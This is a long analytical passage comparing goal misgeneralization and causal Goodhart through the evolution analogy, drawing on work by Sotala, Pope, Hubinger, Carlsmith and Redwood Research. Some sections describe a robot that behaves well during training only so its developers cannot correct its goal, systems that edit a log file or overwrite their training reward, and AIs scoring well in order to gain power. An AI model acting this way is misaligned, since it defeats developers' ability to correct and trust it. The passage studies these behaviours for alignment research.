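Some wants may persist because selection favoured wants that resist argument. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people remain afraid of snakes even after hearing that a particular swamp has none. They imagine a swamp where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful. Someone who crossed it every day for a year would have about a 31% chance of dying, and until then every crossing would seem to confirm that the swamp was safe. If a mushroom instead kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill, the survivors soon learn to avoid it. Fear is more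 useful in the swamp, where experience is misleading, but only if it doesn't fade as soon as people think they know better.

They offer a similar explanation of temptation. A hunter who thinks today's trip is too dangerous is probably right, but someone who thinks food will stay plentiful may be wrong. Selection would therefore favor people whose beliefs had more influence over whether they hunt than over whether they eat a steak already in front of them. This may be why people on a diet put food out of sight even when they are sure they won't eat it.

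Samuelson and Swinkels also think people can treat their wants as evidence. A pregnant woman's cravings may indicate what her baby needs, but an urge to put on 20 pounds before winter is a poor guide for someone with a reliable food supply. They add that people may understand why they have a desire and still disagree with where it leads, so nobody has to conclude that "since sex is fun, it must be good for you".

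### Does this carry over to systems that can read about their objective?

Our ancestors couldn't read about inclusive fitness while selection was shaping what they wanted, but a language model may know a lot about its objective before rewards begin to shape its goals. Developers usually train language models on large amounts of text before rewarding them for particular behaviour, and that text can include descriptions of how developers train and score such models.

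One reason to expect proxies is weaker when a system understands its objective well and can work out how to achieve it, because wanting other things then helps it less. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent that can accurately predict what leads to success gains nothing from also liking the act itself. In the worm experiment, the proxy stopped helping once the agent could plan far enough ahead.

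But training might not give an agent the right goal even if the agent knows what its score depends on. If Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent learned that its score depends on doors, it would still go to the same places whether it wanted doors or red things, as long as every door was red. The knowledge would affect training only if it led agents with different goals to behave differently.

A system can also know its objective without knowing how to achieve it. A chess program has a complete description of checkmate, but it usually can't search to the end of the game, so it plays better if it also values its queen. Similarly, a system may read that developers will score its code with hidden tests but still have to work out which code will pass them. The argument from pre-computation therefore applies to well-informed systems too, although less strongly to those that can plan further and faster.

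The experiments with simulated agents are also only a partial guide to AI training. Singh, Sorg and their co-authors searched for the reward that led each agent to the highest score, much as selection shaped people's wants. When developers train a language model, they fix the reward, and any learned goal has to form inside the network. The experiments show that a proxy can help an agent with limited abilities, but not that ordinary training would find one.

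## Is the human case a failure of generalization at all?

Goal misgeneralization requires a goal that training rewarded, a trained system that took a different goal into new conditions, and a poor result by the original standard. Critics of the evolution analogy have disputed each of these requirements. Some deny that selection ever had a single target, some deny that people are the system it trained, and some think people are doing very well by its standard.

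### Did selection have a single target?

Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself what selection favours. Imagine a breeder who likes pale moths and has 100 moths with a light and a dark version of one gene. Of these, 36 moths have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all 36 of the palest moths reproduce, along with 36 of the mixed moths and 8 of the dark ones. Each passes on 100 copies of the gene. The 120 light copies in the original population become

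36 × 100 + 36 × 50 = 5,400,

which gives the light version a fitness of 45. The 80 dark copies become

36 × 50 + 8 × 100 = 2,600,

which gives the dark version a fitness of 32.5.

The breeder wanted pale moths, and these numbers measure how much the breeder favoured them. It would be odd to say the breeder was aiming at high fitness, because whatever the breeder picks has the highest fitness by definition. The arithmetic stays the same if birds do the selecting. When soot darkened English cities, dark moths were harder for birds to see and became more common, and when the air cleared, pale moths took over again. Sotala concludes that selection has had many targets at different times. Our drives were among them, and we still mostly act on those drives, so there was no single goal for us to misgeneralize.

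This view has some academic support. *Concepts of fitness and selection* examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. But philosophers of biology have not settled the matter. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* describes how definitions based on a trait's causal influence have coexisted for decades with definitions based on differences in fitness.

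One reader of Sotala's essay replied with an example about fur. When animals move from a cold place to a warm one, selection starts to favour shorter fur. But it had always favoured the rule "long fur if it's cold, otherwise short fur" too, and some animals follow one like it. Extending the rule to every environment would produce an enormous strategy for maximizing fitness. Selection equally favours all strategies that give the same results in the conditions so far, and organisms usually end up with one of the simpler ones. The maze agent that learned to go to red things is in the same position, since red things and doors coincided throughout its training. The reply therefore uses Sotala's observation to explain how misgeneralization happens.

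Another reader pointed out that neural network training looks equally fragmented when viewed one step at a time. Each step changes the network in whatever direction reduces its error on the current batch of data. If these separate steps are compatible with a single training objective, a series of selected traits may be too.

Sotala thinks the cases differ because selection can reverse itself completely. Some bacteria kill their rivals by producing a toxin, along with an antidote that protects themselves. Once all the survivors are immune, bacteria that save energy by not making the toxin do better. Later the antidote becomes a waste too, and once no bacteria have it, the toxin is useful again. Still, at every stage the bacteria that spread are the ones that leave the most descendants, so the criterion for selection stays the same even as the favored traits change.

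A harder case for the standard view is selection that lowers a population's average fitness. Sotala describes bushes that evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each plant leaves this many seedlings:

| | Surrounded by bushes | Surrounded by trees |
|---|---|---|
| A bush | 10 | 4 |
| A tree | 12 | 6 |

Trees do better than bushes in either setting, so they take over, and the average number of seedlings falls from 10 to 6. Selection clearly doesn't maximize the population's average. But it has favoured by a single, relative standard throughout, which is leaving more descendants than one's current competitors.

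In the discussion, Sotala accepted a weaker version of the analogy, in which people keep their ancestral drives but acting on them now has different, perhaps drastically different, consequences. Sotala objected to the stronger claim that human history shows AI systems will swerve catastrophically by default, but the weaker version is most of what goal misgeneralization requires. When a reader asked why so few men donate sperm, Sotala answered that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating. This is true, but one would explain a misgeneralized goal the same way.

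If Sotala were right that selection had no single target, causal Goodhart would also fail to apply if we treat selection as the regulator, because the regulator would have no goal. The argument doesn't affect the reading in which people are the regulator, because a man who wants as many descendants as possible has that goal whatever selection favoured.

### Were people trained on ice cream?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, often uses ice cream to illustrate the evolution analogy. Our ancestors evolved to want foods such as honey and cooked gazelle, and never encountered a food with as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream. Pope (2023) replies in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that people learned to like ice cream by eating it, rather than by carrying an old goal into new conditions.

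In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) compares the genome to the code that developers write to train a neural network, and the connections in a brain to the network's weights, which training adjusts. Selection acts on the genome, which determines how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The brain then learns from its own experiences. Pope adds that what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so its offspring have to start again.

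In Pope's account, selection favoured brains that find foods rich in sugar, fat and salt rewarding. When a child today eats ice cream, these reward circuits fire, which makes the child more likely to seek it out again. The child did not first learn to want ancestral foods such as gazelle. Pope describes this as training a fresh copy of the same system on different data, rather than training a system in one environment and then testing it in another.

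This makes liking ice cream look more like the result of a flawed reward signal. In Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, the agent earns little of the reward it was trained to get, whereas the child earns plenty. The child has learned exactly what the reward circuits reinforced, so the flaw, if there is one, is that those circuits respond to sugar and fat even when more of them would be harmful. Pope therefore advises developers "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", but admits that this isn't easy when developers train the reward function itself and don't know exactly what it rewards.

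But the reward circuits are themselves a product of evolution. One reader of Pope's essay replied that selection on ancestral foods could not distinguish between two reward functions that agreed on all of those foods and disagreed only about ice cream. In the ancestral environment, circuits that reward sugar and fat worked as well as circuits that reward a healthy diet. The flaw in the reward signal is then itself a failure to generalize, at the level of evolution instead of individual learning.

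A variation on the maze experiment shows how both descriptions can be correct. Suppose developers breed scoring devices instead of agents. Each device awards points in a maze, a new agent learns from those points, and the developers keep the devices whose agents reach the doors. If every door is red, the developers will keep a device that awards points for touching red things. In a maze with blue doors and red lamps, that device will train a new agent to go to the lamps. The agent has learned what the device rewards, but the device no longer produces agents that reach doors.

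Whether the ice cream case is goal misgeneralization depends on what we count as the trained system:

| Trained system | Standard | What happens with ice cream | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brain, over one lifetime | Reward from its circuits | It earns a lot of reward | Successful learning from a flawed reward |
| Reward circuits, over many generations | Descendants | They reward overeating | A rule that fails outside its old range |
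| Brain and circuits together, over many generations | Descendants | They skilfully obtain food that may harm them | Goal misgeneralization |

The reward circuits alone fit the label poorly because they needn't have a goal. They may respond to sugar by a fixed rule, like the device in Langosco and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. The label fits better if the trained system is the whole person, including their ability to learn. Another reader made a similar comparison with language models, in which evolution corresponds to a model's long training and a human lifetime to the model reading and responding to one prompt. Learning to like ice cream is then part of how the trained system behaves in new conditions.

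Pope's objection succeeds against a simpler version of the analogy, in which each person keeps an old desire despite new feedback. That version would be closer to an AI system that developers release after training. But people who grow up with ice cream are still learning what to like when they first taste it.

The account fits contraception less well. Most people want sex before they have had it, and many buy condoms before their first time, so they can't have learned to do either from the reward of sex with a condom. Pope allows that the genome directly sets up a small part of what the brain does, such as regulating the heartbeat. Sexual desire may depend more on this direct influence than a preference for ice cream does.

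People also don't seem to want whatever their reward circuits would reward most. One reader argued that human values are misaligned with the human reward system, and that this has happened billions of times. For example, many people would refuse a drug they expected to be more rewarding than anything else in their lives. They know how to get more reward but competently pursue other things instead. If this is right, something like goal misgeneralization also occurs within a single lifetime, and Pope's change of perspective does not remove it.

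Pope's account makes causal Goodhart less plausible if we read people as trying to increase their fitness, because a child can learn to like ice cream without any beliefs about descendants. But the account fits the reading in which selection is a principal and reward is its metric. On that reading, an artificial sweetener raises the metric without serving the goal. Ice cream and plentiful sugar are different, because the trouble with them comes from eating too much.

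### Are eight billion people a success?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell (2023) argues that humans are an example of successful alignment. If a typical species of great ape scores 1 for the number of copies of its genes, humans score more than 10,000. Cannell thinks we should judge the species rather than individuals, so it doesn't matter that many people ignore their own fitness. If intelligence tended to turn organisms against what selection favoured, we should see species that became intelligent and then died out because they stopped reproducing. We see none, although ours is the only species we know of with this level of intelligence.

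Critics replied that selection favours genes that become more common *relative to their rivals* in the same population. If everyone had ten times as many descendants, no gene would gain on any other. An individual's relative fitness is

own offspring ÷ average offspring in the population,

so the population's average is always 1, whether it consists of eight billion people or eight thousand. Cannell's measure is a reasonable way to assess how a species is doing, but it isn't the standard by which selection chose between our ancestors. A reader of the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* likewise complained that people in this debate use "inclusive genetic fitness" for two very different concepts.

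A species' large numbers are also weak evidence of its motives, since wheat has spread widely without having any. People developed farming, sewers and vaccines mainly to eat, stay healthy and keep their children alive, and the population grew as a result.

Goal misgeneralization requires the agent to do badly by the original standard, and Cannell's argument is a bigger problem for this part of the definition. People do extremely well compared with chimpanzees, but most do very badly compared with what they could achieve if they tried. One of Sotala's readers estimated that men who don't donate sperm forgo a fitness increase of more than 10,000%. Comparing people with what they could achieve is closer to how researchers judge AI agents. The video-game agent that ran past the coin failed because it could have collected the coin, and it would still have failed if every other agent had done worse.

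Fitness also depends on the period over which it is measured. Suppose one kind of plant doubles in number every year, while another quadruples in good years and halves in bad ones. If they start in equal numbers, the riskier plant is ahead by 4 to 2 after one good year but behind by 2 to 4 after a good year and a bad one. Biologists who study such cases disagree about which measure of fitness to use.

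Human fertility raises the same difficulty. If women everywhere had 1.5 children on average, when 2.1 would keep the population steady, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. At that rate, eight billion people would take about 30 generations, or 900 years, to fall to around 300,000, a high estimate of the number of chimpanzees alive today. For most of that time, humans would still count as a great success by Cannell's measure. This isn't a forecast, because culture may change, and selection would favour people who wanted larger families.

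One of Cannell's critics raised the possibility of uploading, or running a person's mind on a computer. People might want this even if it left no use for their genes, and so far only a lack of technology has prevented it. Cannell answered that an argument from history can't rely on speculation about the future. Someone who has seen the sequence 0, 1, 3, 7 should infer the pattern 2^*N* − 1, and shouldn't reject it because they predict that the next number will be 31 rather than 15. That is fair if the question is what has happened to the human population so far. But uploading is still a useful test of what people want, and developers also need to know what a system would do with options it doesn't yet have.

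In 2026, a critic of the evolution analogy made the more ambitious argument that our drives have served our genes better than a stronger desire for children would have. The critic reasoned that people with other interests maintained communities, studied their surroundings and eventually industrialized, which led to a population explosion. If our distant ancestors had had a stronger drive to reproduce, there might be fewer people today. A reader objected that we can measure how many children people have now, but not whether industrialization depended on people caring about other things.

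The argument is plausible in outline, since simulated agents also ate more worms when they had a taste for novelty. But it explains why selection might favour goals other than fitness, not why we should think people have fitness as their goal. The same drives could have been best for our ancestors' fitness and still lead to small families today.

Dynomight's *Indirect lessons from human alignment* breaks fitness into seven subgoals from a psychological theory of motivation and estimates how strongly modern people still pursue each one. The scores, which Dynomight openly made up, are 10 out of 10 for status, 9.5 for immediate physical needs, 9 for self-protection, 8 each for finding and keeping a mate, 7 for parenting and 6 for friends and family. The average is 8.2.

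Dynomight draws two contradictory conclusions from the human case. One is that selection failed to break fitness down into the right subgoals, because none of the subgoals people have gives them a reason to donate sperm or eggs. The other is that our behaviour is a "remarkable generalization success", because people could have stopped having babies once they had birth control, but many go to great lengths to have them. Dynomight adds that we should judge any success by how much the environment has changed, and that culture is partly responsible for the births that still occur.

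However, we would expect a high average if people had misgeneralized goals. They would pursue status and sex as skilfully as ever, even where these no longer led to many descendants. A low average would suggest that they had become incompetent or lost their old drives. The scores for parenting and for opportunities such as sperm donation, which the seven subgoals leave out, matter most for fitness.

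These arguments matter little for causal Goodhart, which concerns what a particular action does to a particular goal. If people were trying to have descendants, some of them could still choose a means that didn't lead to any, even if the species was flourishing overall.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, use evolution to argue that developers will not be able to predict what advanced AI systems want. They say it would have been hard to foresee that humans would enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails. They expect no "simple, predictable relationship" between what developers think they are asking for and what the system is trained to do, which motivations it develops, or how it acts on them once it has more power.

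This argument is compatible with much of Pope's objection. In the ice cream case, even if the brain learns correctly from flawed reward circuits, the result is still a person who wants something that selection did not favour. The problem is then in the signal that trains the motivations rather than in the motivations that develop, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to have trouble with both.

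In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the comparison for reasons similar to Pope's. Selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing that an organism learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts all of a network's parameters directly. They think human learning is a closer parallel to this training. For instance, someone who grows up in a culture that considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree.

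They are right that selection has much coarser control. But fine control does not help if the feedback fits two goals equally well, as it did for the video-game agent. Their lending example is also less reassuring than it seems. Medieval European merchants were under a religious ban on charging interest, but some combined several permitted contracts to get much the same result as a loan with interest.

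Barnett and colleagues also complain that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about present systems. The claim that goals are unpredictable is stronger than the claim that people misgeneralized. One participant in the debate over Sotala's essay argued that an anthropologist 100,000 years ago would not have described humans as trying to have as many babies as possible. The anthropologist would have noticed empathy, parental instincts and a desire for revenge, and could have correctly predicted that these would last. If so, human goals differed from fitness all along, but someone could have identified those goals by studying people rather than the theory of selection.

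Critics and defenders also disagree about how similar two processes must be before we can draw conclusions about one from the other. In the exchange around *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, one side argues that evolution and AI development share some causes, but that those causes fit into different causal graphs. On this view, a cause that led to trouble in one could be harmless in the other. The response objects that this standard would rule out almost every argument that compares AI with a broader class of past events.

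In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates the claim that people don't maximize fitness from the more controversial claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI system valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness. The second claim depends on how much weight the system gave to goodness and what it could do instead, so it doesn't follow from labeling the human case causal Goodhart or goal misgeneralization. The reviewers' objections don't help us choose between the labels either. If selection is too unlike gradient descent to teach us about AI, that is true whether people who drink diet soda are mistaken about how to spread their genes or just like the taste.

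## What does each label predict when an agent learns how its objective works?

If causal Goodhart explains an agent's failure, the agent should stop pursuing the proxy once it understands its mistake. An agent with a misgeneralized goal has no such mistake to correct, and may use what it learns to get the proxy with less effort.

### Two men learn what condoms do

Learning that condoms prevent pregnancy fixes the mistaken fitness-striver's failure, because he stops using them and his expected births from 100 encounters rise from 0.1 to 2.

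Suppose another man wants sex and would rather not become a father. An encounter gives him pleasure worth 3, a birth would cost him 100, and the chance of a birth is 2% without a condom and 0.1% with one. If an encounter costs *c* in time and trouble, he goes ahead when

without condoms: 3 − 0.02 × 100 = 1 > *c*,

with condoms: 3 − 0.001 × 100 = 2.9 > *c*.

Over the years he has 200 opportunities for sex, with downsides that range evenly from 0 to 4. Before he hears of condoms, he takes 50 of them and can expect one birth. Afterwards he takes 145 and can expect about 0.15 births. Learning about condoms gives him almost three times as much sex and 85% fewer children, whereas the first man had twenty times as many children after learning the same fact.

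### Four robots learn the truth

Developers want a robot to keep the floor clean, and they score it from photographs of the floor. An hour of vacuuming the floor collects 100 grams of dust, while an hour of vacuuming plant pots collects 500 grams of soil, which the robot counts as dust. Four robots with different goals each start with one false belief:

| What the robot wants | Its false belief | What it does at first | What it does once it knows better |
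|---|---|---|---|
| A clean floor | A full dust container means a clean floor | Vacuums plant pots | Vacuums the floor |
| Dust in its container | Plant pots contain almost no dust | Vacuums the floor | Vacuums plant pots |
| Less stuff in the world | Vacuuming destroys dirt | Vacuums the floor | Stops vacuuming |
| A high score | Only a clean floor can earn one | Vacuums the floor | Vacuums the floor, unless fooling the camera is easier |

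Only the robot whose goal is a clean floor gets better at its job by learning how its objective works. It is also the only one whose original failure was causal Goodhart in the strict sense.

The cleaning robot that wants less stuff in the world is Hubinger and colleagues' example of a suboptimality aligned agent. Its goal is wrong, but a mistake or limitation leads it to behave well in training. When it learns that the dirt is only moving from the floor to a bag, it no longer has a reason to clean. They distinguish this from an agent that has the right goal but gets bad results because of its mistakes. Both agents have false beliefs, and correcting them will improve the second agent's behaviour but make the robot's worse.

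The limitation can also be an undiscovered strategy rather than a false belief. Hubinger and colleagues also describe an agent that could get what it wants through a simple strategy that happens to serve the training objective or a complicated one that doesn't. The agent behaves well until it has run long enough to discover the complicated strategy.

This resembles the history of contraception. For most of that history, people who wanted sex but no more children had few reliable ways to avoid pregnancy. Their behaviour served their fitness partly because they couldn't do what they would have preferred. People who were indifferent to having children had no unmet wish for contraception.

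### Knowing an objective without adopting it

An agent can learn about its training objective without changing what it wants. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can acquire information about the objective. In the first, which they call internalization, training adjusts the agent's goal until it matches the objective. In the second, the agent learns about the objective as it learns about anything else, and adds it to its model of the world. People learned about natural selection in the second way, by studying fossils, finches and pea plants, so their goals could stay the same.

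An agent can still have a reason to act on an objective it hasn't adopted. In one of the paper's examples, a robot starts at the bottom of a small grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, and the first two count as training. If it goes to B on either training run, the developers will change it so that it wants to go to A from then on. The robot knows all this.

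If it heads for B immediately, it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it reaches B three times. More generally, with *n* runs of which the first *t* are training, playing along is better if

*n* − *t* > 1.

If all five runs were training, the robot would gain nothing by playing along and would go straight to B. A robot that didn't know about the training would also go straight to B, and the developers would correct its goal after the first run. In this example, knowing about the training makes the robot behave better during training and worse afterwards, and keeps the developers from correcting its wrong goal.

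The robot needs high scores as a means to another goal. An agent that wants high scores for their own sake would also follow the training objective, as long as that was the best way to score. Neither is an agent that pursues fitness but is mistaken about how to achieve it. Good behaviour from a well-informed agent is therefore weak evidence that it wants what its developers want.

### How hard is it to find out what causes what?

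The prediction that knowledge repairs causal Goodhart is useful only if agents can get that knowledge, and Garrabrant was fairly optimistic that they can. Someone who chooses between algorithms by how well they do on test inputs is safe from causal Goodhart, because choosing an algorithm doesn't change how well it works. Someone who has to intervene on a proxy can first use statistical methods to infer the causal structure and check whether the proxy causes the goal.

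Manheim agrees that causal Goodhart is a mistake of understanding but thinks it is much harder to avoid. Even randomized trials can miss how causes interact unless researchers test every combination. Ten factors that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. People often rely on intuition instead, which works badly in complex systems.

Actions can also change the system in ways that nobody studied. In 1958, the Chinese government began a campaign to kill sparrows because they ate grain. But sparrows also ate insects that damaged crops, and the insects spread when the sparrows were gone. Observations of sparrows eating grain, however many and however accurate, would not have revealed this. Manheim expects AI systems to make such mistakes mainly after developers deploy them widely, since test environments are usually simple and fully specified. Telling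 a system to keep its impact small may not help, because it would estimate its impact with the same faulty model.

One reader of Manheim's essay suggested that a good decision procedure would allow for the risk of causal Goodhart and act conservatively where that risk was high. Manheim accepted that extra care in poorly understood areas might work. *Brainstorming approaches to working with causal goodhart*, a comment on the same essay, proposes impact measures that count changes to the world's causal structure. Manheim replied that causal structures can be arbitrarily complex. He added that AI systems might come to understand them better than people do, but would still fail if their capabilities grew faster than their causal understanding.

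The two positions fit different examples. A man can learn what condoms do by reading the packet, but a parent who had a small family in the hope of having more great-grandchildren would have to wait most of a century to see whether it worked. An agent that pursues the objective and understands how it works stops making the mistakes it knows about, which may be a small share of its mistakes.

Two papers also give some support for a broader connection between causal knowledge and Goodhart's law. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, find that a learner unaware of the causal structure behind its data can end up with a proxy misaligned with the true goal. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* goes further and attributes every Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding of the causal relationships between an intervention, a target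 and its measurement. Someone who knew all the relevant facts about these relationships could, in principle, work out the best intervention.

This is plausible for the party that has the goal, which here is the developers. If they had known that their robot was pursuing dust, they would have hidden the plants or built a different robot. But the robot had no misunderstanding to correct, and giving it all the relevant facts would only have led it to the plants sooner.

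### Causal knowledge can serve any goal

A theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) bears on how long causal mistakes can last in capable agents. It concerns an agent whose environment is changed by an intervention. The agent knows what changed but can't retrain. Its regret is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible one. If its regret stays low across a large enough set of such changes, then for almost all decision tasks it must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment. When regret is low, the model's error is at most roughly proportional to it, and an agent with zero regret has an exact model.

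The proof reconstructs the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent accepts a drink if it expects more than 50 calories. We tell it that, with probability *m*, we have replaced the sugar with aspartame. If the sugary version has *C* calories, the expected number is

(1 − *m*) × *C*.

An agent that starts declining when *m* passes 2/3 must think that *C* is 150, since a third of 150 is 50. Adding aspartame to an ordinary sugary drink makes it sweeter but doesn't change a good agent's decision. Together, these responses show that the agent has learned that sugar, not sweetness, causes calories.

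Now suppose a dieter accepts only drinks with *fewer* than 50 expected calories. The dieter also changes their mind at *m* = 2/3, but in the opposite direction. Both agents need the same causal model, even though one seeks calories and the other avoids them. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any goal that depends on the variables in it.

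The result therefore concerns what the agent knows, not what it wants, and it assumes that we already know the agent's goal when we reconstruct its model. If we didn't know the threshold was 50 calories, a change of mind at 2/3 could equally come from an agent that wanted more than 100 calories and thought the drink had 300.

The theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every relevant variable in the environment, and an agent that copes with fewer may have learned only some of the causal relations. It also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as predicting which patients are at risk. Using a condom affects what happens next, so the proof doesn't apply, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend it to such cases. It also doesn't show that an agent will become robust, since some training data isn't enough to determine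 which variable causes which. The theorem does suggest that causal Goodhart should become rarer in agents that succeed under very varied conditions, but it gives no reason to expect the same of misgeneralized goals.

Better knowledge can make goal misgeneralization worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) discusses an agent that plans with two learned models. One predicts the outcome of an action, and the other predicts the reward for that outcome. If the reward model is systematically biased, improving the outcome model can lead the agent to plan more competently for the wrong goal.

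For example, the robot that wants dust at first predicts that it will get 100 grams from an hour on the floor and 50 grams from an hour on the plant pots, so it cleans the floor. The pots would actually yield 500 grams. When the developers improve its predictions enough for it to expect that amount, it goes to the pots instead. A developer who tracked only the accuracy of its predictions would see steady progress.

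Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures that usually help systems generalize may be "ineffective or harmful" when the goal is wrong. But a more accurate model doesn't always have this effect. If the pots really contained only 50 grams, the improved robot would keep cleaning the floor, and would probably do it better.

### The reward in the log file

Whether an agent can separate a proxy from the training objective also affects whether training produces that agent. The behavioral selection model, a 2025 framework for reasoning about this, treats a trained system's behaviour as the product of motivations that gain or lose influence during training. It uses a causal graph of the consequences of the system's actions to predict which motivations will gain influence. A motivation gains influence if the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it.

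Suppose developers train a system to write code. They reward it for passing tests, use the reward to adjust the network, and save a copy of the number in a log file:

logged reward ← tests passed → reward used in training → influence.

If a system that wants a high number in the log file can only get one by passing the tests, it gets as much reward as a system that wants to pass the tests, and training strengthens both motivations equally. But if it can edit the file, it can raise the logged reward without changing the reward used in training, so the edit doesn't strengthen its motivation.

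Editing the file is similar to using contraception, but diet soda is a closer match because editing the file raises the proxy directly. In all three cases, how well the proxy serves the original objective depends on what the agent can do.

It also matters whether the new ability appears during training or after it. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, and the log file can be edited in one training task out of ten. A system that edits the file instead of passing the tests on those tasks, but passes them on the rest, will average 0.9, while one that always passes the tests averages 1. Because of that difference, training can weaken the wrong motivation. If the file can never be edited during training, both systems average 1 and training favors neither. The wrong motivation will then survive until the system finds an editable file after training. Most people are in this second situation,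 because modern contraceptives arrived long after selection had shaped their desires.

The Redwood Research essay *Fitness-Seekers*, which builds on the model, describes the reverse case. A system that wants the reward used in training would overwrite that reward if a bug allowed it, even if its code failed the tests and the logged reward stayed low. Training would then strengthen whatever led it to do this, so the system succeeds by the standard that selects motivations, while its developers get broken code. The human counterpart might be a fertility doctor who secretly uses his own sperm, as several have done. He does extremely well by natural selection's standard, which shows that an agent that pursues the standard itself is not necessarily one we would want.

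### Can an agent change its mind about what it wants?

The agents discussed so far learned new facts but kept their goals. One reader criticized the behavioral selection model for leaving out reflection, in which an agent thinks about its own motivations and revises them. The reader expected reflection to be one of the main influences on what powerful AI systems want. A later clarification of the model says the criticism is right and that reflection might even be the dominant influence.

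People do revise their wants in this way. Some give up meat after thinking about how farms treat animals, although they still like the taste. Someone who reads about natural selection could decide that their purpose is to spread their genes, and start donating sperm. Another reader could resent being a vehicle for genes and decide not to have children. Neither causal Goodhart nor goal misgeneralization predicts which of these will happen, because both describe how an agent acts on the goal it already has. Their predictions about informed agents are therefore most reliable soon after an agent learns how its objective works, before it has had much time to reconsider its goal.

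### Few people have children to gain power

Humans are the only clear natural example of agents that found out what process had selected them. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses them in a thought experiment about AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Imagine that human technology stops at its present level and natural selection continues for a very long time. Three kinds of people might come to dominate:

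- people who value inclusive genetic fitness itself;
- people who value something closely correlated with it, such as having as many children as possible, and aren't trying to increase their fitness even as a means;
- people with long-term goals who increase their fitness as a way of gaining power for their values.

Carlsmith thinks the present looks most like the second possibility, although the things people value, such as pleasure and status, correlate rather poorly with fitness. Few people have children as a strategy for power. Ideological groups that plan over many generations may be the nearest example, and Carlsmith notes that many of the groups that come closest to maximizing reproduction seem to be somewhat like this.

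People have known about natural selection since Darwin published his theory in 1859, and almost none have responded by trying to maximize their descendants, as goal misgeneralization predicts. People have also generally used contraception more as they have learned more about reproduction. If many of them had been trying to maximize their fitness and were only mistaken about how to do it, this knowledge should have led many of them to give up contraception.

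But the human case tells us less about agents that understand the process while it is still shaping them. Only about six generations have passed since Darwin published his theory in 1859, so selection has had little time to favour people who respond to it in particular ways. An AI system may understand its training long before the training ends. Carlsmith argues that training could then push it towards any goal that gives it a reason to score well, as a great many long-term goals would. Assuming standard training methods, he puts the probability at about 25% that a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human system that understands its situation would be performing well in substantial part to gain power for itself or other AI systems. He also notes several differences between AI training and evolution. For example, people have nothing like an AI system's chance to escape from its developers.

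### Remedies

If a system's failures are causal Goodhart, developers should help it understand the world better. They can explain what an intervention does, or have the system test it on a small scale before relying on it. They can also let the system choose among existing options instead of acting on the proxy. Where nobody understands the causes, Manheim's arguments support restricting the methods a system may use, because the system can't foresee which of its actions will backfire.

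More information would not help a system with a misgeneralized goal, and could make its behaviour worse. Developers need to change the goal by training the system in situations where the proxy and the objective require different behaviour. For the maze agent that went to red things, this means training with blue doors. Hubinger and colleagues suggest searching deliberately for situations that expose each wrong goal, but warn that this becomes exponentially harder as the objective becomes more complex. If it takes 20 bits to describe the objective, about a million goals have shorter descriptions, and at 30 bits about a billion do. One well-chosen situation can rule out many of these goals, but developers would still have to think of the right situations.

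Carlsmith recommends doing as much of this training as possible before a system understands how it is being trained. A naive system will openly pursue the wrong goal when it gets the chance, and training can then correct it. But a language model may already be close to understanding its situation when the training begins. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that developers might limit a system's access to information about its objective, though they doubt this is always possible. Limiting what the system knows is almost the opposite of the remedy for causal Goodhart.

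Systems that want or need high scores call for a different kind of test. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system full control over its own training in an isolated environment. A system that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if this means the developers will never deploy it. A system that wants lasting influence would refuse, but a system might also refuse because it doesn't believe the developers. If they train it to pass such tests, it may learn not to trust them, or training may favour systems that are better at hiding what they want.

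Developers could also test a system by telling it exactly how its proxy differs from their goal and watching what it does. If the robot shows that it understands where the soil comes from and keeps vacuuming the plant pots, its goal is probably to collect dust. If it goes back to the floor, its goal may have been a clean floor all along, or it may have changed its behavior because it knows the developers are watching.

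## What do experiments on AI systems show?

Researchers have rarely told an AI system how its proxy differs from its goal and then observed what it did. Most experiments have changed what a learner could see during training, which can alter its goal as well as its beliefs. Language models allow a more direct test because researchers can explain the difference to them in words.

### A dog and a barometer

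In 2021, Ashton, in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a small task to see whether standard learning algorithms commit causal Goodhart. A dog in Scotland is deciding when to go for a walk. High air pressure usually brings sunshine and low pressure usually brings rain. The dog can't see the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time. It can also press a button that sets the barometer to "high" and does nothing to the pressure:

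button → barometer ← pressure → weather.

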